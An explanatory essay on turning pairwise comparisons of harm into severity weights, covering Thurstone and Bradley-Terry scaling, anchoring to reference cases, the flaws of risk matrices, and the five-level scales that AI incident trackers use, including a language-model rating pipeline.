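# Anchoring pairwise harm comparisons to reference cases in AI incident severity scales

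## Why a ranking of harms does not yet give severity weights

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or contributes to it. Regulators, companies and public databases record such events, and they usually want to record severity too: how bad the harm was, apart from how likely the event was. The difficulty is that the harms have so little in common. One approach begins with a judgment that most people find easy, which of two incidents is worse, and turns many such judgments into numbers by means of reference cases, incidents whose numbers somebody has fixed in advance. This conversion goes by the name of anchoring. (The psychological bias of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

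Suppose a regulator has four incidents to assess. A warehouse robot crushed a worker's hand. A chatbot exposed the medical records of 40,000 patients. A trading program lost a pension fund $30 million. Someone used an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a teacher. The regulator wants to know whether this quarter was worse than the last one, and which developer to inspect first. Ranking the four incidents answers only part of this. For the rest, the regulator needs severity weights, scaled so that an incident with a weight of 10 is ten times as bad as one with a weight of 1.

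### What each kind of scale permits

The standard vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing their meaning.

An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order preserves the scale. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences also have meaning. Converting between the two requires multiplying by one constant and adding another, and it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, and the only change that preserves the scale is multiplying every value by a constant, as when converting inches to feet.

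A ranking of harms does not justify averaging severity levels, because the average depends on which numbers label the levels. Suppose two developers each have three incidents on a four-level severity scale, the first at levels 1, 1 and 4 and the second at levels 2, 2 and 3. The averages are 2 and 2.33, so the second developer looks worse. But if the scale is ordinal, "4" only means "worse than 3", and the regulator could just as well have labelled that level 10. The averages would then be 4 and 2.33, and the first developer would look worse. The relabelling does not change the order of the incidents or the medians, which are still 1 and 2.

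An interval scale is enough for comparing average severity, but not always for comparing totals. Suppose one developer has three incidents scoring 1 each, for a total of 3, and another has a single incident scoring 4. An interval scale permits adding 1 to every score, which changes the totals to 6 and 5 and reverses the developers' order. A regulator who wants to compare totals of unlike incidents across lists of different lengths therefore needs a ratio scale.

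Some statisticians reject these rules. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) collect half a century of their objections in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, including Frederic Lord's story of a professor accused of selling unusually low football jersey numbers to the freshmen. Jersey numbers are only names, yet a statistician can sensibly average them to test the accusation. On this view, which calculations make sense depends on the question the analyst wants to answer. Stevens also conceded that averages of ordinal data are often useful. These points seem right, but a regulator who wants to know how much harm there was in total still needs numbers that stand for amounts.

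### Thurstone's crime study

The same problem arises in ranking crimes. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. In each pair, 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the offence they thought more serious, guessing if the two seemed equal, but they did not have to say how much more serious it was. Such a judgment is called a pairwise comparison (health researchers say "paired comparison").

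Thurstone inferred how far apart two crimes are in severity from how much judges disagree about which is worse. He reasoned that if 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C, then A and B lie much farther apart than B and C.

To turn this into arithmetic, Thurstone supposed that each offence has some average seriousness for the group, and that individual perceptions scatter around the average in a bell curve. The perceived difference between two offences then scatters in a bell curve too, and the share of judges who call i worse than j is the share of that curve lying above zero:

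P(i judged worse than j) = Φ(s_i − s_j)

The s terms are latent scores, the cases' positions as estimated from all the votes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a proportion. A distance of 0 gives an even split, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. Thurstone worked backwards, looking up the distance for each observed proportion in a probability table and summing the distances for each offence to find its place on the line. This model is the simplest of five versions that Thurstone laid out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), and it assumes that perceptions of every case are equally spread out.

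The scores reproduced the votes fairly well. Seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562. From these scores and a separate estimate of the scatter for each offence, Thurstone calculated that 83% of the students should call seduction worse, and 82% did. For other pairs, his predictions were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. At the top of the scale, rape scored higher than homicide, even though 56% of the students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. This happened because the scores also depend on how each offence compared with the other seventeen.

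Much current work uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which replaces Φ with the logistic function:

P(i judged worse than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, and describes uses from tennis rankings to chatbot rankings. The model is convenient because the distance between two cases is the logarithm of the odds. If 73% of judges call one case worse, the odds are 73 to 27, and the distance is ln(73/27), or about 1.

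### Where the zero and the unit come from

Both formulas contain only the difference between two latent scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted proportion unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose a zero, and Thurstone set it at vagrancy, the offence the students judged least serious. With that zero, seduction scores 1.46 times as high as forgery. If he had set vagrancy at 1, the ratio would have been 1.28, and the students' votes cannot determine which ratio is right.

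The choice of zero point can also hide changes in judgment. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, repeated the study with 260 students some seventy years later and compared the old and new results on scales from 0 to 100, with vagrancy at 0 in both. The two sets correlate at 0.51, which Stone calls a remarkable similarity, though others might call it moderate. Bootlegging had fallen a long way. But if students had come to regard vagrancy itself as more or less serious, the comparison could not have shown it, because vagrancy was fixed at 0 both times.

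The unit is stranger than the zero because it is an amount of disagreement. Thurstone measured distance by the typical scatter in the judges' perceptions. If 73% of judges call a certain data leak worse than a certain fraud, the logistic gap between the two is 1. If clearer descriptions then halved the scatter in the judges' perceptions, the gap would become 2 and the majority 88%, although neither the leak nor the fraud had changed. In *Toward a Resolution of the Fechner-Thurstone Legacy*, Stevens (1961) thought it curious and improbable that anyone should measure magnitude by residual "noise".

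This objection to reading latent scores as amounts of harm is hard to answer, but anchoring avoids much of it. If the same judges also compare the reference cases, making every description clearer stretches the gaps between reference cases by the same factor as all the other gaps, so the weights do not change.

Anchoring does not help when perceptions of severity vary more for some cases than for others. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling met this problem in *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, which deals with criminal sentences measured in units as different as pounds of fine and days of custody. Their six experts in criminal law all agreed that some types of sentence cover a much wider range of severity than others. To adapt their example, suppose community orders turn out more severe than fines 80% of the time. If both have the same spread, the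 gap between them is about 1.2 times that spread. If community orders have twice the spread of fines, the same 80% implies a gap of about 1.9 times the spread of fines. Assuming equal spread would cause the same error with AI incidents. Judges will vary far more over "a privacy breach", which might be a leaked street address or a leaked HIV diagnosis, than over "a broken wrist that heals in six weeks".

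Statisticians often write the Bradley-Terry model with "strengths" in place of latent scores, and these can also be mistaken for severity weights because they are positive numbers with meaningful ratios. The strength of a case is e raised to its latent score, and the chance that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The ratio of two strengths is therefore the odds that a judge picks one case over the other. In the example of the leak and the fraud, the odds that a judge picks the leak are 2.7. With the clearer descriptions they rise to 7.4, but this does not mean that the leak has become nearly three times as bad.

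### One set of votes, four sets of weights

A small example shows how much is missing. Suppose judges compare three incidents and call A worse than B in 73% of judgments, B worse than C in 73%, and A worse than C in 88%. The logistic gaps are about 1, 1 and 2, so the percentages are consistent with placing C at 0, B at 1 and A at 2. Thurstone's formula fits almost as well, since from the first two percentages it predicts 89% for the last pair.

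Now fix the weights of two of the incidents. If C weighs 1 and A weighs 3, and weights rise in a straight line with latent scores, then B weighs 2. If C weighs 1 and A weighs 100, and the line is straight on a logarithmic scale, so that each step up multiplies the weight by the same factor, then B weighs 10. The same votes fit both. Crossing the two choices gives four answers for the weight of B:

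| Reference cases | Straight line | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1, A = 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| C = 1, A = 100 | 50.5 | 10 |

The votes only place B halfway between the other two. The reference cases determine how far apart those two are, and the curve determines what "halfway" means.

Testing the curve requires a third reference case, because the logarithmic line and the straight line both pass through the first two. If C weighs 1, A weighs 100, and B is independently known to weigh 12, the logarithmic line is slightly off for B and the straight line is off by a factor of four.

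The example also assumes that the incidents lie on a single line. Under either model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by a majority at least as large as the larger of those two. Fang and colleagues point out that this fails for patterns like rock-paper-scissors, which no set of latent scores can reproduce. Comparisons between different kinds of harm could plausibly produce such patterns if judges attend to bodily injury in one pair and to the number of people affected in the next. This failure is detectable because there are many more comparisons than scores. The crime study fitted only 18 free numbers to 171 proportions, which left ample data to test whether a single line fits.

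### Pairs on which everyone agrees

The method estimates the distance between two harms from how much people disagree about which is worse, and they don't disagree about the extremes. Everyone will say that an accident that kills 500 people is worse than a sprained ankle. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a tiny case. If A wins all five comparisons with B, the likelihood of that record is proportional to p^5, where p is the probability that A wins. The likelihood is largest when p is exactly 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap. A thousand unanimous votes would give the same estimate, whether they compared a sprained ankle with the 500 deaths or with a broken leg.

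Near-unanimous votes are not much more useful than unanimous ones. If 99 of 100 judges agree, the logistic gap is 4.6, and if the last judge joins them, it is infinite. Thurstone warned that an observed proportion of 0.99 is less reliable than one of 0.55 and proposed weighting the observations accordingly, with a formula that gives the 0.55 about nine times the weight. The choice of model also begins to matter at these extremes. If both models are scaled so that a 73% majority is a gap of 1, a 99% majority is a gap of 4.6 in the Bradley-Terry model and 3.8 in Thurstone's, and a 99.9% majority is a gap of 6.9 and 5.0 respectively. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) allows that both models' curves relating gaps to majorities may be wrong and estimates the curve from the data instead, but where every vote goes the same way there is little to estimate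 it from.

Trynes (1993) had 78 New Zealand students and army personnel compare ten crimes, from murder down to the possession and use of cannabis. They were unanimous on so many of the 45 pairs that the analysis needed a scaling method made for incomplete data. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling asked their experts to compare only 30 of 153 possible pairs of criminal sentences, the ones where either sentence might conceivably be the harsher.

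Analysts can get finite gaps by adding a penalty that pulls all the latent scores toward one another. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models* discusses several versions of this penalty. This may be enough for forecasting the next match between two players, but it is less satisfactory for severity, because the size of the gap between the sprain and the 500 deaths then comes from the penalty the analyst picked.

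The condition for finite scores without a patch goes back to a 1957 result by Ford. It requires that, however the cases are split into two groups, some case in each group has been judged worse than some case in the other at least once. A list containing only sprains and mass deaths fails this condition, because no sprain is ever judged worse than a mass death. An incident that harmed nobody would make a natural zero for the scale, but it also fails the condition because it loses every comparison, which sends its latent score to minus infinity. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that other gaps in the comparisons may leave the odds between two cases undetermined, with every probability from 0 to 1 fitting the data equally well.

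A scale that runs from minor injury to mass death therefore needs cases in between, close enough in severity that people disagree about their order. Suppose there are eleven cases, and each is judged worse than the one below it 73% of the time. The two ends are then about 10 log-odds units apart, and if people compared them directly, only about one judgment in 22,000 would favor the less likely order. But 1,000 judgments, split evenly among the ten neighbouring pairs, are enough to estimate the full distance with a standard error of about 0.7. Comparing cases two or three steps apart as well would reduce that error further.

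The cases in between have to differ in kind as well as in size. A series of one death, five deaths and twenty deaths is useless for this purpose because everyone agrees on the order. People disagree, however, about whether one death is worse than twenty crushed hands.

Designers can also pick pairs as the votes come in. In simulations from *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026), choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes recovered the ranking best when judges made few or a moderate number of errors. The study scored strategies on the ranking, though, and a design that gets the order right could still get the distances between harms wrong.

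### Calibrated and stipulated reference cases

Reference cases supply so much of the information that the source of their weights matters. The scale's designers choose the weight of a stipulated reference case, while the weight of a calibrated case comes from measurement or an earlier study. Disability weights, which express the health lost in a condition as a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death), are one source of calibrated cases.

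Stipulating the score of a single case is harmless, as the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime* (1984) shows. The bureau was unhappy with crime rates that count 100 extra pocket pickings the same as 100 extra murders. For a 1977 survey, interviewers told 60,000 people that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, and asked them to rate other crimes in proportion, with 20 for twice as serious and 40 for four times as serious. Each person rated 25 crimes from a list of 204. Scoring the bicycle theft at 100 would have multiplied every score by ten and left every ratio unchanged, because the respondents supplied the ratios.

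People may not be able to supply meaningful ratios. In the survey, a bomb that kills 20 people scored 72.1, and a bomb that kills one person scored 43.9. Taken at face value, these scores make twenty deaths about 1.6 times as bad as one, and two bombings that kill one person each worse than a single bombing that kills twenty. A bomb that slightly injures one person scored higher than a bomb that slightly injures twenty, 33.0 against 30.5. The bureau suggests this may be because people who rated one of these items had often not seen the other. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling object to this method because answers vary so widely from person to person that the scale depends on who happens to be in the sample. They also cite workshops on the risk of arrest in which participants ordered the scenarios consistently but attached arbitrary numbers to them. This is the main argument for asking people only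 which harm is worse.

Stating a reference case still improves direct ratings. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people using ordinary labelled scales seemed to judge a humiliating prank as immoral as a war crime involving murder, or more so. This effect disappeared when people rated the acts relative to an explicit benchmark. But the choice of benchmark can also affect the ratings. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, who rated two wrongs as further apart when they scaled up from the milder one than when they scaled down from the worse one. The same incidents might therefore be rated closer together if the benchmark is a death than if it is a stolen bicycle.

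Pairwise votes contain no ratios, so one reference case is not enough to turn them into severity weights. In the example with three incidents, C = 1 only sets the unit, but A = 100 is a claim that A is a hundred times as bad as C, and B's weight of 10 depends on it. Designers can make such a claim as a decision about values, as legislators do when they set penalties, but they should tell readers that it is a decision. If they use a calibrated case instead, the claim rests on a measurement or study that others can check, but it applies only to the kind of harm that was measured. Designers can use a disability weight to quantify the warehouse worker's crushed hand, but not the pension fund's $30 million.

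## Risk matrices and what their severity levels lose

Many organisations grade harms with a risk matrix instead of severity weights. In *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022) describe the standard form as a table with ordered categories of severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell gives a level of risk. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used a five-by-five version modelled on Britain's National Risk Register. Its severity levels are "limited", "minor", "moderate", "significant" and "catastrophic", and its likelihood levels run from under 0.2% to over 25%. Colours usually show the priority, with green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and red for risks that need reducing. The severity axis can also be used alone, as in five-level scales for AI incidents.

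### Multiplying the levels

The levels usually have numbers, and many users multiply the severity number by the likelihood number to get a risk score. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* describes this as the traditional method. The score resembles expected harm, which is severity times probability, but the level numbers are not amounts. In the matrix from *Critical incidents in acute pain management*, a German study of hospital incident reports, an event that happens once a year gets a 2 for likelihood and a daily event gets a 5, so an event 365 times as frequent gets a number only 2.5 times as large.

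When each level represents several times as much as the one below, the level numbers behave like logarithms and should be combined by addition. Suppose each step on either axis is a fivefold increase, and a hazard at level 1 on both axes has an expected harm of one unit. A hazard at severity 5 and likelihood 1 then has an expected harm of 5⁴, or 625 units, and a hazard at severity 2 and likelihood 3 has 5³, or 125. Adding the levels gives 6 and 5, which ranks the two hazards correctly, while multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which reverses the order.

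Some users notice that the level numbers act as weights, and change the numbers. *From intra- to extra-uterine*, a study of how to transfer a premature baby to an artificial womb, began with a four-by-four matrix and raised the number for the top severity level from 4 to 12 to focus on severe failures. A major but unlikely failure had scored 4, the same as a minor failure that seldom happens. It now scored 12, the same as a serious failure that happens frequently. The change at least made the decision about how much severity should count explicit, but the matrix gave the team no basis for choosing 12 over 8 or 40.

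### Cox's conditions for a coherent matrix

In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox worked out how well a matrix can agree with the quantities behind it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument in detail. Cox measured severity and likelihood from 0 to 1, defined risk as their product, and imposed three conditions.

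The first, weak consistency, requires every point in a red cell to represent a larger risk than every point in a green cell. A red cell therefore can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a red cell sits directly above a green cell, with the border at a likelihood of 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.49 is green and has a risk of 0.44. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.51 is red, though its risk is only 0.31. Weak consistency also keeps red out of the bottom row and the left column, because every cell there contains some risks close to zero.

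Betweenness, the second condition, requires that a small increase in both severity and likelihood not move a hazard directly from green to red. A two-by-two matrix always fails this condition, because a hazard can pass from green to red through the point where the four cells meet.

The third is consistent colouring, which would ideally give equal risks the same colour. No matrix can do this, because lines of equal risk curve downwards across the grid while cell edges are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore enforced the condition only for red and green and allowed violations involving yellow.

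Together, the conditions make the left column and bottom row green and allow no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one. In a five-by-five matrix the designer has some choice, but the cell for the rarest catastrophes must still be green.

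This rule will seem perverse to anyone who worries mainly about rare catastrophes. It depends on the bottom row extending to a probability of zero, so a designer could avoid it by giving that row a minimum probability above zero. But Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, reach the same rule in weather forecasting for a practical reason. There is always some tiny chance of extreme weather, so a yellow cell in the bottom row would, if taken literally, mean a permanent warning.

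Even a matrix that meets all three conditions only guarantees that red hazards have a higher risk than green ones. With both axes of the three-by-three matrix divided into thirds, a hazard with a severity of 0.95 and a likelihood of 0.32 is green, and one with 0.35 on both axes is yellow, although the green hazard has about 2.5 times the risk. The matrix does not rank hazards within the same cell. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Cox's figure that a typical matrix can unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

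The errors are worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which is common. Take a two-by-two matrix with both axes cut at 0.5, and suppose that likelihood always equals 0.8 minus severity:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | Low | 0.16 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | Medium | 0.07 |

The matrix ranks B above A, although A has more than twice the risk. The ranking is wrong for every pair of low-rated and medium-rated hazards on this line, because those rated low all have a risk of at least 0.15 and those rated medium all have less. Tossing a coin would give better results than following the matrix. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* reports limited confirmation of this concern in a public health example, and advises analysts to consider how frequency and severity are likely to be correlated before they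 fill in a matrix.

### Thirty matrices from the oil and gas industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how engineers use matrices in practice. They searched an industry database and found 527 papers. They discarded those from before 2000, kept the ones that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and removed repeated examples, which left 30. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than the red cells.

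Their main example is a six-by-six matrix for drilling hazards that a trade magazine had presented as a "typical industry risk assessment matrix". It covers three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid. The table gives each one's score twice, first with 6 as the worst level on each axis, and then with 1 as the worst, where the lowest product comes first.

| Outcome | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Score, 6 worst | Score, 1 worst |
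|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | $3 million | 40% | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Well-control problem | $12.5 million | 10% | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Blowout | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

With 6 as the worst level, the scores rank the three outcomes in the opposite order to their expected losses. Reversing the numbers moves the blowout from last place to first. Five of the 30 papers use the reversed numbering and the rest don't, and Thomas and colleagues see no scientific basis for either choice. The losses are midpoints of bands, and the blowout figure is partly an assumption because the top band has no upper limit.

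The ranking reverses because the engineers multiply the levels. If they added them instead, the ranking would be the same whichever end they numbered from, though it would still put fluid losses first. Band widths also affect the ranking. Thomas and colleagues stretched and shrank the bands on one axis at a time, under both numbering systems, and the ranking changed in three of the four set-ups.

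The study also illustrates range compression, the loss of information when very different harms get the same level or neighbouring levels. The top severity level begins at $20 million, so a $20 million loss gets the same level as a loss 2,500 times as large, $50 billion, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP. Lower on the scale, the loss grows by 380% between the midpoints of levels 3 and 4, while the level number grows by 33%. Thomas and colleagues divide the first percentage by the second to get 11.4, which they call the "lie factor", a term borrowed from criticism of misleading charts. Across nine of the published matrices, the average lie factor on the severity axis ranged from 1 to 745, even after they replaced the top level's infinite upper limit with a finite one.

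A severity scale that compresses large differences in harm isn't necessarily misleading, since it may be openly logarithmic. The compression causes errors when people treat the level numbers as amounts of harm, by multiplying them or, as some analysts have done with AI severity levels, averaging them.

### How people read the numbers

Experiments suggest that readers make this mistake even when they have the right information. Sutherland and colleagues told 1,273 people that each level on their scales was five times as large as the one before. People who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly answered an average of 7.61 out of 18 questions about comparing risks, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 correctly answered 10.39. The second group still did better when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the labels. In an earlier experiment with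 1,426 people, a standard matrix did no better than a short paragraph of text on these comparisons.

This is good evidence that people reason better when they are shown ratios, but the experimenters made up the ratios for severity. The National Risk Register defines its likelihood levels by probability ranges, each about five times higher than the last, while its impact scale is ordinal. Before labelling the impact levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, a government would have to find out whether each level is five times as severe as the one below it.

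The colours of a risk matrix themselves affect which measures people prefer. A leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre reports that people preferred measures that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most often.

Two more recent studies test an alternative in which experts draw a rectangle on the grid to show the range of severity and likelihood they consider plausible. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025), healthcare professionals assessed the same scenarios with both methods, and the results differed systematically, most of all for probability. The choice of method therefore affects the results, but the difference does not show which method is more accurate.

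### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a consultant who defends risk matrices, accepts that they have many limitations. He values them because they produce quick results in a workshop, make priorities somewhat more consistent, and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. He also complains that critics choose badly designed matrices and vague risks. He points out that the blowout in the drilling example is an event with many possible causes and consequences, which would be hard to rate by any method. His complaint is partly fair, but the matrix in that example came from the industry's own press, and Cox's results hold for any such grid, however carefully its users define the risks.

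A familiar format also gives people a shared vocabulary. *Managing psychosocial hazards in the workplace*, which fills a matrix with data on 7,242 employees of a German steel company, defends the format partly because works councils and personnel departments can use the results. But people can use the same word to mean different things without noticing. Thomas and colleagues found that "frequent" meant more than once a year in one oil and gas paper and more than once in ten years in another. They also cite an experiment in which people whose guidelines defined "very likely" as above 90% still took it to mean anything from 43% to 99%.

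The strongest practical argument for risk matrices is that data are often sparse. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* describes the resulting trade-off, in which a few broad categories separate risks poorly, while many narrow ones require more precision than the evidence can support. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment*, agree that matrices can work with vague information, but object that the expert has to pick a single level even when unsure. A rectangle or a numerical range needs no more data and shows the uncertainty.

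People also need some help combining severity and probability. Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, found that a simple sum of the two explained 54.0% or 38.4% of the variance in people's risk ratings, depending on how they measured risk. Adding the product of severity and probability to the model explained only another 1.5 or 2.4 percentage points. They conclude that aids such as matrices have a role, though an aid that multiplies level numbers corrects one error and introduces another.

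Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with matrices and argues for replacing them with fully quantitative methods. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* opposes abandoning matrices entirely, especially for organisations with very diverse hazards, but offers no replacement for cases where the frequency or severity of harms is unknown. Thomas and colleagues accept that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any discussion of risks helps, but they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. A matrix seems defensible for structuring a discussion of risks, but much less so for calculating priorities.

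### Which faults severity weights would cure

Severity weights would fix the errors that come from treating level numbers as amounts. If weight is proportional to the money lost, a $50 billion blowout weighs 2,500 times as much as a $20 million one. Multiplying a weight by a probability then gives an expected harm, and the result doesn't depend on whether the levels are numbered from the top or the bottom. But each incident needs its own weight, because a single weight for the whole "catastrophic" level would again compress the differences between incidents in it.

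Weighting the severity levels does not make the likelihood axis more precise. Suppose the drilling engineers knew the three losses exactly but knew the probabilities only by their bands. Severe fluid losses, at 20% to 40%, would have an expected loss of $0.6 million to $1.2 million. A blowout, at 1% to 5%, would have an expected loss of $0.5 million to $2.5 million. These ranges overlap, so the engineers still could not tell which risk was larger.

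Dividing a continuum into cells causes other faults. Taggart and Wilke describe a weather service that issues no warning for any severity level with a probability below 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and so produces no warning. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and produces a yellow warning, although the first forecast is more threatening. More accurate severity weights would not help as long as the service checked each level separately against the 10% threshold. Taggart and Wilke propose redefining the levels as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The first forecast then has a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse and produces at least a yellow warning.

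A scale that only records how bad past incidents were needs no likelihood levels, so Cox's colouring rules and the problem with rare but severe hazards do not apply to it. Range compression still applies in full, and the boundaries between severity levels are still arbitrary.

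## How current AI incident scales define severity

The most developed severity scale for AI incidents gives each harm category its own five levels. These levels have the same weaknesses as the severity axis of a risk matrix, and they are also hard to compare across categories, since a level 4 privacy breach may not be as bad as a level 4 loss of life. Regulators and international bodies mostly use a simpler threshold, above which somebody has to report an incident or respond to it.

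### From a list of harms to a five-level scale

In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) created a set of labels for incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and applied them to 100 cases. One label gave each incident a single level of overall severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines "negligible" as a minor inconvenience or expense, "moderate" as injuries but no deaths, "severe" as grave injury or death for a small number of people, and "critical" as many deaths. The same levels also covered financial, political and civil-liberties harms, with wording such as "materially affected" for moderate harm and "significantly disrupted" for severe harm.

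The 100 labels do not quite follow these definitions. Eight of the incidents involved deaths, but only six are labeled "severe" and at most one is labeled "critical", so at least one fatal incident must have a lower level or no level.

CSET's next framework, set out in Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), had no severity levels. It offered a way to decide what harm had occurred and left severity to a future version. The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as psychological harm or a violation of privacy, because intangible harm is harder to verify. A third party can confirm that an arm is broken, but if a child watches a violent video, the harm may occur whether or not the child cries, and it is hard to establish afterwards. Reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm has happened, so they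 are unlikely to agree on how severe it was.

Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, supplied the severity levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a scale that uses numerical criteria where possible and has ten categories based on CSET's. The categories are physical harm, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

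This became the scale of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates the incidents in the AI Incident Database. By November 2026 the tracker had 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the added categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. They partly address the lack of adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, which Gomez and Machado had pointed out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. Gomez and Machado also wanted a way to adjust severity when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable.

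The tracker rates one incident at a time, so it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Its lowest level, "Negligible", covers both small harms and incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An incident that cost somebody $9,000 therefore gets the same financial loss rating, 1, as an incident that cost nobody anything.

### How a language model assigns the levels

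Mylius's original tool makes two calls to Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In the first, the model summarises the reports about an incident and lists the harms by category. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius withheld the original reports at this stage because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. The tool stores a short justification for every rating, which helps people find out why a rating is wrong.

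Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two levels away from the one a human would give for around 20% of incidents, and further off for some others. Ratings were less accurate in the qualitative categories than in those with numbers. An error of one level can be large, because the lower limits of adjacent levels for financial loss differ by a factor of at least 100. If the model puts a $5 million loss at level 4, that loss gets the same rating as losses 20 to 2,000 times its size. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, consider a disagreement rate of 20% unacceptable for deciding when to act.

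The company Arcola AI now runs the tracker's pipeline. The AI Incident Tracker reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, with details to follow in an article. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on how often two experts agree, which could be anything from almost always to little more than chance.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tests a pipeline that extracts an amount of harm from each incident and adds up the amounts for each period. It treats agreement between pairs of humans as the ceiling and checks whether pairs of a human and the model fall in the same range. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The test covered injuries from autonomous vehicles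 and harms from chatbots, with three to six human pairs and three or four mixed pairs for each. Only one pair, a mixed one, agreed perfectly, possibly because the human had seen the model's answers. The paper rightly calls the test a sanity check.

Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that harms in different categories are equally bad when they share a level. If the table puts a certain privacy breach at level 4, a careful human and a careful model will both answer 4 because the table is clear, whether or not the breach is as bad as the deaths at that level.

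### What the levels contain

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, print a full ten-category version of the scale, adapted from CSET and Mylius for a survey of experts. Four of its columns, slightly shortened, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
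| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
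| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

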